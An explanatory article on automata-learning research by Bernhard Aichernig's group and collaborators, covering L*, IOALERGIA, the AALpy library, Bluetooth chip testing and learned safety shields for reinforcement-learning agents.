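# Automata learning for verifying AI: the work of Bernhard Aichernig's students and collaborators

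## Who are these researchers, and what is automata learning?

Automata learning is a set of methods for inferring how a system behaves without examining its internal workings. An algorithm sends the system inputs, or uses recordings of earlier runs, and builds a state machine that reproduces the observed outputs. A computer can search that state machine exhaustively for unwanted behaviour, which is rarely possible with the system itself. Researchers have often applied these methods to network protocols. A group that Bernhard Aichernig led at Graz University of Technology in Austria has also applied them to AI, particularly agents that learn by trial and error.

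### The group in Graz and its collaborators

Aichernig works in formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses mathematics to specify and check software. Aichernig's doctoral thesis, *Systematic Black-Box Testing of Computer-Based Systems through Formal Abstraction Techniques* (2001), was already about systems whose inner workings are hidden. According to Aichernig's *CV* (2025), Aichernig held a faculty post at the United Nations University in Macao from 2002 to 2006 and was affiliated with Graz until April 2025. Aichernig is now a full professor at Johannes Kepler University Linz and leads its Institute of Formal Models and Verification.

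Three of Aichernig's doctoral students matter most here, including Martin Tappler and Andrea Pferscher. By 2019, Tappler was publishing with Aichernig on models of systems that behave randomly, and TU Wien Informatics now lists Tappler as a postdoctoral researcher in its Cyber-Physical Systems group. Pferscher came to the subject through security. In the thesis *Automata Learning for Security Testing and Analysis in Networked Environments* (August 2023), Pferscher learned models of software for Bluetooth, the messaging protocol MQTT and virtual private networks, and found specification violations in all three.

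Edi Muškardin first heard of automata learning in one of Aichernig's master's lectures and contributed student work to Pferscher's thesis. Muškardin (2024) then applied the methods to neural networks and trained agents in an August 2024 thesis, *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*. Tappler, who was in Vienna by then, co-supervised the thesis with Ingo Pill of Silicon Austria Labs, a research centre for electronic systems.

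Silicon Austria Labs also paid for that thesis. The university and the centre ran a joint Dependable Embedded Systems Lab, and Muškardin credits Willibald Krenn and Aichernig with managing the project that allowed for basic research. Pferscher's funding came instead from a university project on the dependable Internet of Things, the Austrian Research Promotion Agency and a European programme.

Bettina Könighofer, Roderick Bloem and Kim Larsen are collaborators with their own lines of research. Könighofer is assistant professor of Formal Methods and Machine Learning in Graz, and works mainly on reinforcement learning, verification and runtime monitoring (Graz University of Technology, *Bettina Könighofer*). Larsen is at Aalborg University in Denmark and worked with Aichernig and Tappler on systems whose behaviour depends on timing (e.g. Aichernig, Larsen and colleagues, 2019, *Time to Learn*).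 All three collaborators wrote a 2022 paper with Tappler and Muškardin about shields, components that block an agent's risky actions (dblp, *Martin Tappler*).

### State machines, decision processes and policies

The simplest state machine in this field is the deterministic finite automaton (DFA). It has a finite set of states, a finite alphabet of inputs, a start state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function that gives exactly one next state for every state and input. In *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean*, Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026) work through a two-state example that behaves like a lamp with two buttons. The lamp starts lit, button *a* toggles it, and button *b* switches it off.

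A sequence of button presses is a word, and the automaton accepts a word if the lamp is lit at the end. It accepts *aa* and the empty word (ε), and rejects *a*, *b* and *ab*. The set of all accepted words is the automaton's language. A language is regular if some DFA accepts exactly its words. The Mealy machine, a close relative of the DFA, is a better fit for devices that respond to every message with another message. It attaches an output to each transition and has no accepting states.

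Now suppose the toggle button wears out and works only nine times in ten. Pressing *a* no longer has a single outcome, so a DFA can't describe this lamp, but a Markov decision process (MDP) can. For each state and action, an MDP gives the probability of every possible next state. Here, P(lit | dark, *a*) = 0.9 and P(dark | dark, *a*) = 0.1. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system reached that state.

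Reinforcement learning (RL) adds a reward to each step, and the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agent's policy is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Training aims for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. If every step with the worn lamp lit earns a point and the agent must always press something, the best policy is to press *a* every time, because when the lamp is lit, *a* fails to turn it off one time in ten, while *b* always turns it off. A policy for two states is easy to write down. Deep RL stores the policy in the weights of a neural network, where nobody can simply read it, and Muškardin asks what model lies behind such a system's decisions.

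### Running L* on the lamp

Passive learning starts from a fixed set of traces, and the group's later work relies heavily on one passive algorithm, IOALERGIA. In active learning, the learner chooses the inputs. The classic active algorithm is L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. In her set-up, a learner sends two kinds of query to a teacher. A membership query checks whether a given word belongs to the hidden language. An equivalence query submits a complete automaton as the learner's hypothesis, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample, a word that the automaton wrongly accepts or rejects.

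L* keeps the answers in an observation table. The upper rows, the set S, are words that stand for known states. The lower rows are the same words with one more input. The columns, the set E, are endings added to each word to tell states apart. At the start, S and E both contain only ε, and three membership queries fill the table. The lamp is lit after ε, dark after *a* and dark after *b*.

In that table, the row for *a* has the entry 0, and no row in S matches it. L* requires the table to be closed, meaning every row in the lower part must also occur in the upper part. The learner therefore moves *a* into S and queries *aa* and *ab*.

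| Part of the table | Word | Lamp lit afterwards (column ε) |
|---|---|---|
| S, the known states | ε | 1 |
| S, the known states | *a* | 0 |
| One input further | *b* | 0 |
| One input further | *aa* | 1 |
| One input further | *ab* | 0 |

The table must also be consistent, meaning that if two words in S have equal rows, appending the same input to both must also give equal rows. Here the two rows in S differ, so the table is consistent. Each distinct row in S becomes a state, and the lower rows supply the transitions. From the dark state, *a* leads back to the lit state (the row of *aa* is 1), and *b* keeps the automaton in the dark state (the row of *ab* is 0). The learner submits this automaton, and a teacher that knows how the lamp behaves confirms it. The run takes five membership queries and one equivalence query.

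The same five answers also fit a different system. Angluin's running example is the language of words with an even number of *a*s and an even number of *b*s, whose smallest automaton has four states. It also accepts ε and *aa* and rejects *a*, *b* and *ab*. A learner facing that language would therefore propose the lamp's automaton, and only the equivalence query can reveal the mistake. The word *bb* is a counterexample because two presses of the off button leave the lamp dark, but *bb* has an even number of each letter and so belongs to the language.

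L* adds the counterexample *bb* and its beginning *b* to S. The table is now inconsistent because *a* and *b* have equal rows, but *aa* is in the language and *ba* is not, so *a* and *b* cannot lead to the same state. The learner separates them by adding the ending *a* as a new column. In the run that Mascherbauer and Aichernig report, the next hypothesis fails on *bab*, and the one after that has the correct four states.

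### What L* guarantees

For decades, the guarantees of L* were proved only on paper, separately from the programs people ran. Mascherbauer and Aichernig implemented the algorithm in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs, and proved the guarantees for the executable code itself. To their knowledge, this is the first mechanically checked proof of the classic algorithm. About three quarters of the roughly 2,400 lines of Lean are proof.

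The Lean version splits the requirements on Angluin's ideal teacher into two separate properties, which is useful for applying L* to a real system. A teacher is sound if every counterexample it returns is genuine, and complete if it confirms only correct hypotheses.

Soundness is enough to prove that L* stops. After the learner adds a genuine counterexample to the table, its next hypothesis agrees with that counterexample and with every earlier answer. By Angluin's central theorem, any automaton that fits the earlier table but accepts a different language from the earlier hypothesis must have more states, so each counterexample adds at least one state to the hypothesis. Two words that no ending can tell apart always have equal rows, and by the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a standard result about regular languages, there are exactly *n* distinguishable groups of words, where *n* is the number of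 states in the smallest correct DFA. No hypothesis therefore has more than *n* states, and L* stops after at most *n* − 1 counterexamples.

None of this guarantees that the result is correct. Under soundness alone, the learner can output the two-state lamp even when the hidden language needs four states. If the teacher is also complete, the learned automaton accepts exactly the hidden language and is its smallest DFA, which is unique except for the names of its states.

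The usual substitute for an equivalence query is to run many input sequences on both the hypothesis and the real system and compare the outputs. Any difference is a genuine counterexample, provided the system answers reliably, but finding none shows only that the two agree on the sequences tried. Testing a hidden system can therefore be sound, but it cannot prove the hypothesis correct. The random tester in the Lean article draws 500 ten-letter words for each equivalence query. With a two-letter alphabet there are 1,024 such words, so it cannot try them all, and it cannot find a fault that takes eleven inputs to appear.

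Complete checks are possible, but they require additional knowledge about the hidden system. If the target automaton is known, searching all combinations of its states and the hypothesis's states will find any difference. Systematic test suites, such as those generated by Chow's W-method, can prove a hypothesis correct, assuming the hidden system has no more than a stated number of states. For a neural network or a chip with unknown firmware, somebody has to supply that number, and the tests cannot check it.

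### Trust in AI-written code

Mascherbauer and Aichernig motivate their article by asking whether anyone can trust the complex algorithms that AI coding agents now produce without formal guarantees. They regard a formal proof as the strongest guarantee for a critical algorithm, and they want that proof to be about the program that actually runs.

They also describe their own use of such agents. During the original work, language models invented library theorems and left holes in proofs, so the two researchers used only selected ideas from the models and checked those by hand. They wrote the core themselves, including Angluin's lemmas and the termination proof. For a later revision, they used Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5. The agent restructured the teacher's guarantees, added the end-to-end theorems on correctness, minimality and uniqueness, and proved that the random tester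 is sound. It also drafted parts of the article.

Lean checks every proof the same way, whoever or whatever wrote it. By their account, a human reviewer still has to check that the theorems state the intended properties. That is less work than reading 2,400 lines, but it isn't trivial. If the agent had stated correctness for every teacher, when it holds only for complete ones, Lean would have rejected any attempted proof, but it would have accepted a proof of a true but irrelevant theorem. These remarks concern whether a program meets its specification, and they are Aichernig's most direct public statement on trusting AI's output in the works discussed here.

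### Six Bluetooth chips

Pferscher applied L* to six Bluetooth Low Energy chips from several manufacturers. Bluetooth Low Energy is the low-power version of Bluetooth used in devices such as smart watches, so the study shows how the method works on ordinary hardware, without AI. Buyers often have no access to a chip's firmware, so each chip was treated as a black box that the learner could reach only by radio.

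A USB radio dongle or a development board acted as the phone that initiates the connection. A mapper, the software that performs the abstraction, linked it to the learner. The mapper turned nine abstract inputs, such as "connection request", into real packets, and reduced the packets that came back to short labels. Without it, the learner would have had to treat every possible packet as a separate input. The learner was a version of L* for Mealy machines from AALpy, the Graz group's Python library. The set-up extended one that Tappler and colleagues had designed for network protocols.

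L* needs every query to start from the same state, so the dongle had to end the old connection and check that the chip was advertising itself again. Radio packets also got lost or came late, which made the same query produce different answers. Repeating every query would have taken too long, so the software repeated one only when its answer contradicted an earlier one, and kept the most frequent result.

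For the procedure that sets up a connection, the smallest model had 3 states and took 12 minutes to learn, while the largest had 16 states and took a little over an hour. Every tested chip behaved differently, and one sequence of six messages was enough to tell them apart. One chip answered every request for its version number, although the Bluetooth specification allows only one answer per connection.

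The crash occurred during pairing, the procedure in which two devices exchange keys for encrypted communication. Pferscher learned models of this procedure for three chips, and the models had between six and eleven states. One chip, the CC2650, crashed when it received an encrypted request to pause encryption instead of an encrypted reply confirming the start of encryption, followed by a message ending the connection. It then stopped responding until someone reset it by hand.

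A crash like this is solid evidence of a fault even if the learned model is incomplete, because it happened on the device. The absence of other faults in the models is much weaker evidence that the devices have none. Each equivalence query in the connection experiments tried ten random sequences of ten inputs per state, or thirty tests for the three-state model. About 3.5 billion sequences of that length are possible from each state. No test found a counterexample for any chip. The study considered this enough for a first exploration and recommended more tests for firmer conclusions about a device.

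Pferscher could not learn a model of one chip, the CC2640R2, with the full set of inputs. The chip answered a certain feature request early in the experiment but later stopped answering it, possibly because earlier pairing requests had changed something inside it. Repetition did not resolve the inconsistency, and the observation table of L* has only one cell for each word, so it cannot record two different answers to the same word. Pferscher got a model only by leaving out one of three inputs.

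## How are models learned when a system behaves randomly?

L* relies on a system always giving the same answer to the same word. Pferscher could usually settle inconsistent answers from the Bluetooth chips by majority vote, because the variation came from the radio link. But the worn lamp itself behaves randomly. After two presses of *a*, it is lit in 82% of runs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and dark in the other 18%. A majority vote would record "lit", and L* would learn a model of a lamp that never fails. To include the failure rate, an algorithm that learns an MDP has to count how often each answer occurs.

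### IOALERGIA, step by step

When the Graz group learns models of random systems passively, it usually uses an algorithm from Aalborg University. *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2012) adapted an older algorithm, ALERGIA, to systems that take inputs. Larsen was one of the paper's six authors, all of them at Aalborg.

IOALERGIA needs traces in which outputs and inputs alternate, such as *lit, a, dark, a, lit*. Every input must keep appearing in the traces, so the simplest way to record them is to choose inputs at random.

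The algorithm first arranges the traces as a tree. The root is the first output, each branch is an action together with the output that followed, and traces with the same beginning share a path. Each branch also records how many traces follow it. The tree describes the traces exactly, but it is far too large. For a simulated slot machine with 437 states, one tree had more than 48,000 nodes.

Many of those nodes represent the same state, reached by different routes. IOALERGIA finds these duplicates by keeping a set of confirmed states, which at first contains only the root, and examining the nodes directly below that set one at a time. If a node matches a confirmed state, the algorithm merges the two. Otherwise, the node becomes a confirmed state.

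Two nodes match if they have the same output, if each action leads to similar proportions of outputs from both, and if their successors match in the same way. Suppose an action occurs n₁ times at one node and a certain output follows f₁ times, with n₂ and f₂ as the numbers for the other node. The proportions are similar enough if

|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| < (√(1/n₁) + √(1/n₂)) · √(½ · ln(2/ε))

The right-hand side comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how much an observed proportion is likely to differ from the true probability. Lowering the parameter ε allows larger differences, which leads to more merges and a smaller model.

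In the lamp's tree, one dark node follows *a* and another follows *b*. Say the traces continue from them like this:

| Dark node | Presses of *a* | Lamp lit next | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| After *a* | 40 | 37 | 0.925 |
| After *b* | 50 | 44 | 0.880 |
| Both, once merged | 90 | 81 | 0.900 |

With ε = 0.05, the last factor in the formula is 1.36 and the limit is (0.158 + 0.141) × 1.36 = 0.41. The proportions differ by 0.045, which is below the limit, so this comparison passes. Pressing *b* leaves the lamp dark at both nodes, so that comparison passes too. If the nodes further down also agree, IOALERGIA redirects the branch for *b* to the first dark node and adds up the counts. When no candidates remain, it divides each count by its total, which gives P(lit | dark, *a*) = 81/90 = 0.9.

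If *b* had damaged the toggle so that only 20 of the 50 presses worked, the difference would have been 0.525 and the second node would have become a separate state. Detecting smaller differences takes much more data, about 740 presses at each node to separate 0.9 from 0.8. With four presses at one node and five at the other, the limit is 1.29, and since two proportions can't differ by more than 1, every such pair passes the test. Counts get small deep in the tree, so with too little data IOALERGIA tends to merge states that have the same output but behave differently.

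This problem goes away with enough data. In the original experiments, two million recorded symbols were enough to recover all 1,727 states of a larger slot machine. Mao and colleagues also show that IOALERGIA finds the true structure and probabilities in the limit. The highest and lowest probabilities of any property in linear temporal logic, such as "the player eventually wins ten coins", converge as well.

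The convergence result allows the true system to behave randomly, but only if the current state, the action and the observed output together determine the next state. The Aalborg group deliberately broke this condition with a slot machine whose middle reel had two bar symbols that looked identical but were linked to different odds on the other reels. The overall winning probabilities were still learned well, but with bars on the first two reels, the true chance of a third was 0.30, while in the learned models it was between 0.03 and 0.07. The same thing can happen with a trained agent, because an abstraction deliberately gives different situations the same label.

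### An active learner for MDPs

IOALERGIA can only use what the traces contain. In *L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (2019), Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues let the learner choose its own experiments. To their knowledge, their algorithm was the first L\*-based one for MDPs that can run by testing a real system. Tappler, Aichernig and Maria Eichlseder worked on it in Graz, and Giovanni Bacci and Larsen in Aalborg. A journal version followed in 2021.

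They start with an ideal teacher that can supply every probability exactly. Each cell of the observation table then holds a distribution over the next output. In their example, pressing the button on a coffee machine after inserting a coin produces coffee 80% of the time and resets the machine the other 20%. With this teacher, the algorithm provably stops with the smallest correct MDP, much as ordinary L* does.

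The practical version replaces the distributions with counts. It needs only two operations on the system: a reset, and a step that performs one input and returns the output. The rows of the table are traces, the columns are continuations, and each cell records how often each output followed that trace and continuation.

Two rows from the same state almost never have identical counts, so the learner checks whether they are compatible. Their traces must end in the same output, and no column may differ significantly. The learner mainly tests for differences with the same Hoeffding bound as IOALERGIA. It also treats two rows as different if an output occurs in a cell of one row but never in the matching cell of the other, provided both cells have enough samples.

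Unlike equality, compatibility is not transitive, so two rows that clearly differ can both be compatible with a third. The learner therefore takes the row with the most observations, groups all compatible rows with it, and repeats this with the remaining rows. Each group becomes a state. Where a cell has too few samples, the learner adds a transition to an artificial state labelled "chaos" to the hypothesis, and keeps sampling to get rid of that state.

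Some of the sampling repeats rarely seen traces to improve their counts. The rest searches for counterexamples by steering the system towards a randomly chosen state of the hypothesis and mixing in random inputs. Any output that the hypothesis rules out is a counterexample. The learner also compares all its counts with the hypothesis. Because a counterexample found this way can arise by chance, the teacher is no longer sound in the sense of the Lean proof, and the argument that L* must stop no longer applies. The user sets a stopping rule instead, for example that 99% of the rows must be compatible with exactly one group.

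Tappler and colleagues prove that, as samples accumulate, with probability one the learned model has the right states and transitions from some point on, and its probabilities converge to the true ones. The theorem gives no bound on how many samples this takes. It applies to a simplified version of the algorithm, with purely random test inputs and a significance level that shrinks as the data grow. In their experiments, they steered the tests and kept the level at 0.05 because that worked better.

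### Four simulated systems

To compare with IOALERGIA, the team used four simulated systems and hid the true MDPs from both learners. Two are gridworlds in which a robot crosses terrain such as sand and mud and sometimes slips onto a neighbouring tile. The robot observes only the terrain, so many tiles look alike. The third system is a protocol in which two processes try to agree on a coin toss, and the fourth is a small version of the Aalborg slot machine. Both learners received about the same amount of data.

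The distance in the table measures how much a learned model's behaviour differs from the true system's, with 0 meaning identical. Larsen and Bacci also helped develop the software for it.

| System | True states | States, L* for MDPs | States, IOALERGIA | Distance, L* for MDPs | Distance, IOALERGIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gridworld | 35 | 35 | 21 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Second gridworld | 72 | 72 | 31 | 0.11 | 0.58 |
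| Coin protocol | 272 | 163 | 94 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Slot machine | 109 | 109 | 97 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

These gaps affect verification results. In the first gridworld, the best strategy reaches the goal within 11 steps with probability 0.962. The active learner's model gives 0.965, but IOALERGIA's gives 0.231, so anyone relying on IOALERGIA's model would wrongly conclude that the strategy is unlikely to reach the goal in time.

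The data could explain some of this. IOALERGIA learned from random walks that averaged eight outputs, which may be too short to reach the goal often. But the team also tried IOALERGIA on the traces the active learner had collected, and the models were less accurate overall.

Both algorithms can miss failures, as the coin protocol shows. Under worst-case scheduling, the first process ends on heads and the second on tails with probability 0.107, but in both learned models that probability is exactly 0. Many of the protocol's states are so hard to reach that the active learner never visited them, and neither algorithm can learn a failure that doesn't appear in its samples.

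The extra accuracy also takes more time. The active learner needed five hours for the slot machine, while IOALERGIA needed about nine minutes. Tappler and colleagues argue that sampling usually takes longer than computing. The slot machine required 7.5 million traces, which would take 42 hours at 20 milliseconds each. That is a fair defence of the algorithm's running time, but it is discouraging for anyone who wants to learn a model of real hardware, such as Pferscher's Bluetooth chips, where every reset required a new radio connection.

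### Stochastic Mealy machines

Learning a more compact kind of model can reduce the number of samples needed. As an MDP, the coffee machine has three states: idle, coin inserted, and coffee served. The idle and coffee-served states respond identically to all later inputs. They are separate only because this kind of MDP attaches outputs to states, and their outputs differ.

A stochastic Mealy machine attaches outputs to transitions, as an ordinary Mealy machine does, and gives each transition a probability. Two states are then enough to model the coffee machine. In the worst case, an equivalent MDP has n times as many states, where n is the number of outputs, and the learner has to collect samples for each state.

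Tappler, Muškardin, Aichernig and Pill developed the active learner for these machines in *Active Model Learning of Stochastic Reactive Systems* (2021). Muškardin devotes a thesis chapter to this learner and adds a passive version.

### AALpy

Most people use these algorithms through AALpy, the group's open-source Python library, which appeared in 2021. Muškardin designed it to make automata learning easy to combine with machine learning. AALpy learns deterministic, nondeterministic and probabilistic models, including DFAs, Mealy machines, MDPs and stochastic Mealy machines.

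To connect a system for active learning, the user writes a short piece of Python that resets the system, performs one input and returns the output. AALpy supplies the learning algorithm and a choice of testing strategies to use in place of equivalence queries. For passive learning, the user only has to provide a list of traces.

The library first focused on active learning. von Berg and Aichernig (2025), in *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning*, added a general implementation of state merging, the family of algorithms that includes IOALERGIA. Internally, every model is an automaton with a count on each transition. The user chooses whether outputs belong to states or transitions, and whether behaviour is deterministic, nondeterministic or stochastic. The user can also supply a function that decides whether two states are compatible, and another that scores possible merges.

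RPNI, a well-known algorithm for deterministic systems, accepts any merge that doesn't contradict the data. In AALpy it needs only the two settings and no extra function. A related algorithm, EDSM, gives priority to merges supported by more evidence, and its scoring function is three lines long.

IOALERGIA needs its Hoeffding test and a switch that makes the test use counts from the original tree instead of the partly merged automaton. The switch is needed because later tests assume independence, and two sets of samples are no longer independent once they have passed a test and the algorithm has pooled them.

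This should mostly help people who design new algorithms or want to build in knowledge about a particular system, because they can change the merging rule without rewriting the rest.

### Use by others

von Berg and Aichernig call AALpy well established. They list uses in reinforcement learning, communication protocols, neural networks, black-box checking, anomaly detection, software testing and process mining. Two further works reuse it inside other learning algorithms, which is a stronger form of adoption than a citation. But this is the developers' own list, and its first three subjects are ones the Graz group works on itself. Process mining and anomaly detection are more likely signs of outside use.

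Bacci, Anna Ingólfsdóttir and colleagues (2021), in *Active Learning of Markov Decision Processes using Baum-Welch algorithm (Extended)*, compared IOALERGIA with their own method. Larsen was a co-author, so the comparison was not fully independent. Bacci, Ingólfsdóttir and Raphaël Reynouard later released Jajapy, a library that competes with AALpy.

Their method starts with a model of a chosen size and random probabilities, then adjusts the probabilities to make the recorded traces as likely as it can. They tested it on a smaller version of the 2019 gridworld, with 1,000 training traces of length 10. The average log-likelihood of a training trace, where higher is better, was −4.2 under the true model, −4.9 under theirs and −13.8 under IOALERGIA's. IOALERGIA's model also could not produce some of the 100 test traces. The comparison is only with the IOALERGIA algorithm, not with AALpy as a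 whole, and it used far fewer traces than the 2019 gridworld experiments, which used hundreds of thousands.

Bacci and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires the user to choose the number of states in advance, and that a model that is too large often overfits. Their method was also slower than IOALERGIA by orders of magnitude in all their experiments. IOALERGIA's running time grows only linearly with the amount of data.

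## What can a learned model do for an agent while it trains?

An RL agent usually learns that an action is dangerous by taking it. In a simulation this does little harm, but a real robot may hit a wall. A shield can block the action beforehand if it has a model that predicts the consequences. For a 2022 paper, Tappler, Muškardin and Stefan Pranger worked with Könighofer, Bloem and Larsen on learning that model from the agent's own experience. Aichernig did not co-author the paper.

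### Shields and the models behind them

Bloem and Könighofer first worked on shields for conventional control software. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) brought the idea to RL. The user writes the safety rules in temporal logic and supplies a rough model of the environment, and an algorithm computes the shield from these before training starts. During training, the shield corrects an action only if that action could lead to a violation.

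One of their examples is a hot water tank whose level must stay above 0 and below 100 litres. Opening the valve lets in one or two litres a second, up to one litre a second flows out, and each new valve setting must last at least three seconds. If the tank holds 94 litres, opening the valve breaks no rule at that moment, but six litres could flow in before the controller may close it again, bringing the level to 100. The shield therefore has to block the action. This can be calculated from the flow rates and the timing rule, without knowing how much energy the heater uses, which is what the agent is trying to learn.

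The survey *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes the calculation as a game against the environment. The algorithm starts with the set of states that break a rule. It adds every state from which the environment can force a violation, and repeats this until the set stops growing. The shield permits only actions certain to keep the agent out of this set.

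This guarantee is absolute, but it holds only for the model. If the model wrongly represents a state as harmless, the shield won't protect the agent from it. The survey lists obtaining a reliable model as an open challenge.

Treating the environment as an opponent is also too strict when some risk is unavoidable, as on a slippery floor. In 2020, Nils Jansen, Könighofer, Sebastian Junges, Bloem and colleagues published a version for MDPs that calculates how likely a violation is, and the 2022 work builds on it.

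### Learning the model during training

In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) begin with no knowledge of the environment. Their first model has a single state, and their first shield allows every action. The agent trains for a fixed number of episodes, and the software records a trace of each. IOALERGIA then learns an MDP from all the traces so far, a Graz tool called Tempest computes a new shield from that MDP, and the agent continues training with the new shield.

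The learned MDP only has to describe the parts of the environment that matter for safety. Before learning, the software removes the rewards from the traces and replaces each state with an observation that contains only safety-relevant information. In the experiments, the agent moves around a grid and knows its coordinates. The abstraction replaces the coordinates with the type of terrain and a list of the neighbouring tiles that are pits. For example, all tiles with terrain c whose only neighbouring pit is on the right get the same observation. The user has to supply this abstraction, so the method depends on somebody knowing which features matter.

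While the agent moves through the grid, the software tracks its state in the learned MDP. After each step, the action and the new observation determine the next state, and the shield looks up which actions it allows there. The agent then chooses among those actions at random or based on its current estimate of the reward.

At first, many of the actions do not appear in the traces. During training, the software assumes that an untried action leaves the agent in the same state of the model, and so does not change its safety. Assuming that untried actions are unsafe would block them all, and the agent would never learn. For the final shield, which stays in place after training, Tappler and colleagues propose treating untried actions as violations.

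### The blocking rule

For each state and action in the learned MDP, Tempest computes a safety value, val(s, a, h). This is the probability of avoiding a violation for the next h steps if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts as safely as possible. The shield blocks the action if

val(s, a, h) < λ · optval(s, h)

where optval is the safety value of the best action available in that state. With λ = 0.95, the rule works like this:

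| Best safety value | Cut-off (0.95 × best) | Value of another action | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.9405 | 0.90 | Block |
| 0.50 | 0.475 | 0.48 | Allow |

The shield blocks an action with a 10% risk in the first state and allows one with a 52% risk in the second, because even the safest alternative there has a 50% risk. The advantage of a relative rule is that at least one action always passes. With a fixed limit of, say, 5%, the agent would have no allowed action in the second state unless the designer added a fallback.

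At each step, λ = 0.95 lets the agent accept a risk up to five percentage points higher than the lowest available.

### Twenty-four gridworlds

The team tested the method on three shapes of gridworld, each in eight sizes. The agent earned 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 100 for entering a pit and lost half a point per step. On slippery tiles, it sometimes moved in a direction it had not chosen. It used tabular Q-learning, a basic RL method that keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each state.

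Each run had 30 rounds of 1,000 episodes, with a new model and shield after every round. The team repeated each experiment 30 times. The shield looked two steps ahead. After each round, the team switched off random exploration and measured the policy over 1,000 further episodes. Shielded agents kept their shields during these episodes, so their results reflect the policy and shield together.

In the zigzag worlds, the direct route crosses slippery tiles next to pits. The shield made almost no difference in the three smallest worlds. In the fourth, shielded agents reached a positive average return after about 10,000 episodes and unshielded ones after about 15,000. In the two largest, unshielded agents still didn't reach the goal consistently after 30,000 episodes. But the shielded agents' results varied more between repetitions, and in the largest world some still had many violations at the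 end. Tappler and colleagues suspect that the learned MDPs sometimes missed information relevant to safety.

The wall worlds have fewer slippery tiles, and these are further from the best route. Shielding again made hardly any difference in the three smallest worlds. In the largest, shielded agents needed about 18,000 episodes to reach the goal consistently in all 30 repetitions, while unshielded agents did not consistently find a good policy within 30,000.

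In the slippery shortcuts worlds, the agent could save time by passing close to pits, but the shield had almost no effect at any size. Unshielded agents found safe paths there, possibly because the pits were further from the best routes than in the zigzag worlds.

Tappler and colleagues suggest that the size of the learned models explains this. In the three smallest wall worlds, the learned MDP had slightly more states than the grid had tiles, so it was no more compact than the agent's own table. In the other five it was smaller than the grid, and the larger the gap, the more the shield helped. This explanation is plausible, since a small model can generalize from one pit to every similar pit. However, larger worlds also have longer routes and rarer rewards, which make unshielded learning harder anyway, and results from eight worlds of one shape can't distinguish between the two explanations.

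An abstraction can produce a model larger than the original. When several tiles share a label, the observation no longer shows which tile the agent is on, so IOALERGIA has to distinguish the tiles by the routes that led to them. This can take more states than there are tiles.

### How safe is the agent?

The agent has to fall into pits before the learned model can include them. In the first zigzag episodes, agents with and without shields consistently fell in, and in the fourth world the shielded agents began to reach the goal only after about 7,000 episodes. Tappler and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot enforce absolute safety. Their evidence supports faster learning with fewer violations, which is useful in a simulator but doesn't make it safe to train a physical robot from scratch.

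The learned probabilities may also be wrong. Tempest computes exact safety values for the learned MDP, but IOALERGIA is guaranteed to learn a correct MDP only in the limit of unlimited data. In the 2019 gridworld comparison, one of IOALERGIA's models greatly underestimated the highest probability of reaching the goal in time. A similar error in a safety value would make the shield block harmless actions or allow dangerous ones.

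Even with a perfect model, the blocking rule can let risk accumulate. Suppose every state offers one action with no risk and another with a 5% risk of immediate disaster. With λ = 0.95, the shield allows the risky action every time. An agent that always takes it has about a 40% chance of disaster within ten steps (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, examine this weakness in general. They analyse a rule that compares risks instead of chances of staying safe, and allows an action if its risk is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest available risk. They state that neither this rule nor its variants guarantee any overall level of safety, because the rules apply to each decision separately. Junges, a co-author, also worked on the 2020 shields and the 2025 survey, so the criticism comes partly from within the field. The survey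 had already described the same problem for shields with a fixed limit. In its example, taking a risky action once is acceptable, but the shield allows it at every step, so the resulting policy can break the overall limit.

Heck and colleagues prove that, in general, no shield can enforce the overall limit and still allow every policy that respects it. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to room 1 or room 2. Each room has one safe door and one that leads to certain disaster, and the overall limit is a 50% chance of disaster. A policy that takes the bad door only in room 1 meets the limit, and so does one that takes it only in room 2. A shield that allows both policies must leave both bad doors open, so an agent can take the bad door in whichever room it enters and meet disaster every time. The shield can't prevent this by watching the agent, because each run visits only one room. If the limit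 is zero, the classical shields of 2018 are both safe and as permissive as possible.

For limits between zero and one, Heck and colleagues propose shields that commit to one room. The algorithm starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions. It then takes the agent's recorded choices one at a time, calculates the worst overall risk if the shield also allowed that choice, and accepts the choice only if the total stays within the limit. The algorithm can also run during operation, provided the shield changes only between episodes, because changing it during an episode can let unsafe policies through.

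One of their tests is a power-management problem with an agent that ignores safety. With the overall limit set to 5%, the results were:

| Shield | Chance of a bad outcome | Share of choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | All |
| Classical | 0% | 77.1% |
| Relative, additive variant | 47.9% | Almost all |
| Built during operation | 4.7% | 83.9% |
| Built from recorded choices | 5.0% | 84.8% |

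The additive variant limits how much risk an action may add, so it is the closest of these to the λ rule. It had no effect in this test, but in some others it stayed within the limit and was more permissive than the new shields.

The new guarantees assume that the MDP is fully known, an assumption that Tappler and colleagues set out to avoid. Heck and colleagues say that their shields could work with learned models if those models came with formal guarantees of accuracy. IOALERGIA gives no such guarantee for models learned from a finite set of traces, so at present a user who relies on a learned model cannot also have a guaranteed limit on risk.

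### Learned shields from Japan

Waga, Castellano and colleagues, based mainly in Kyoto and Tokyo, developed learned shields in the same year in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022). They also learn a model from the agent's traces and rebuild the shield as training continues, but they use a variant of RPNI, the state-merging algorithm for deterministic systems, to learn a Mealy machine instead of an MDP.

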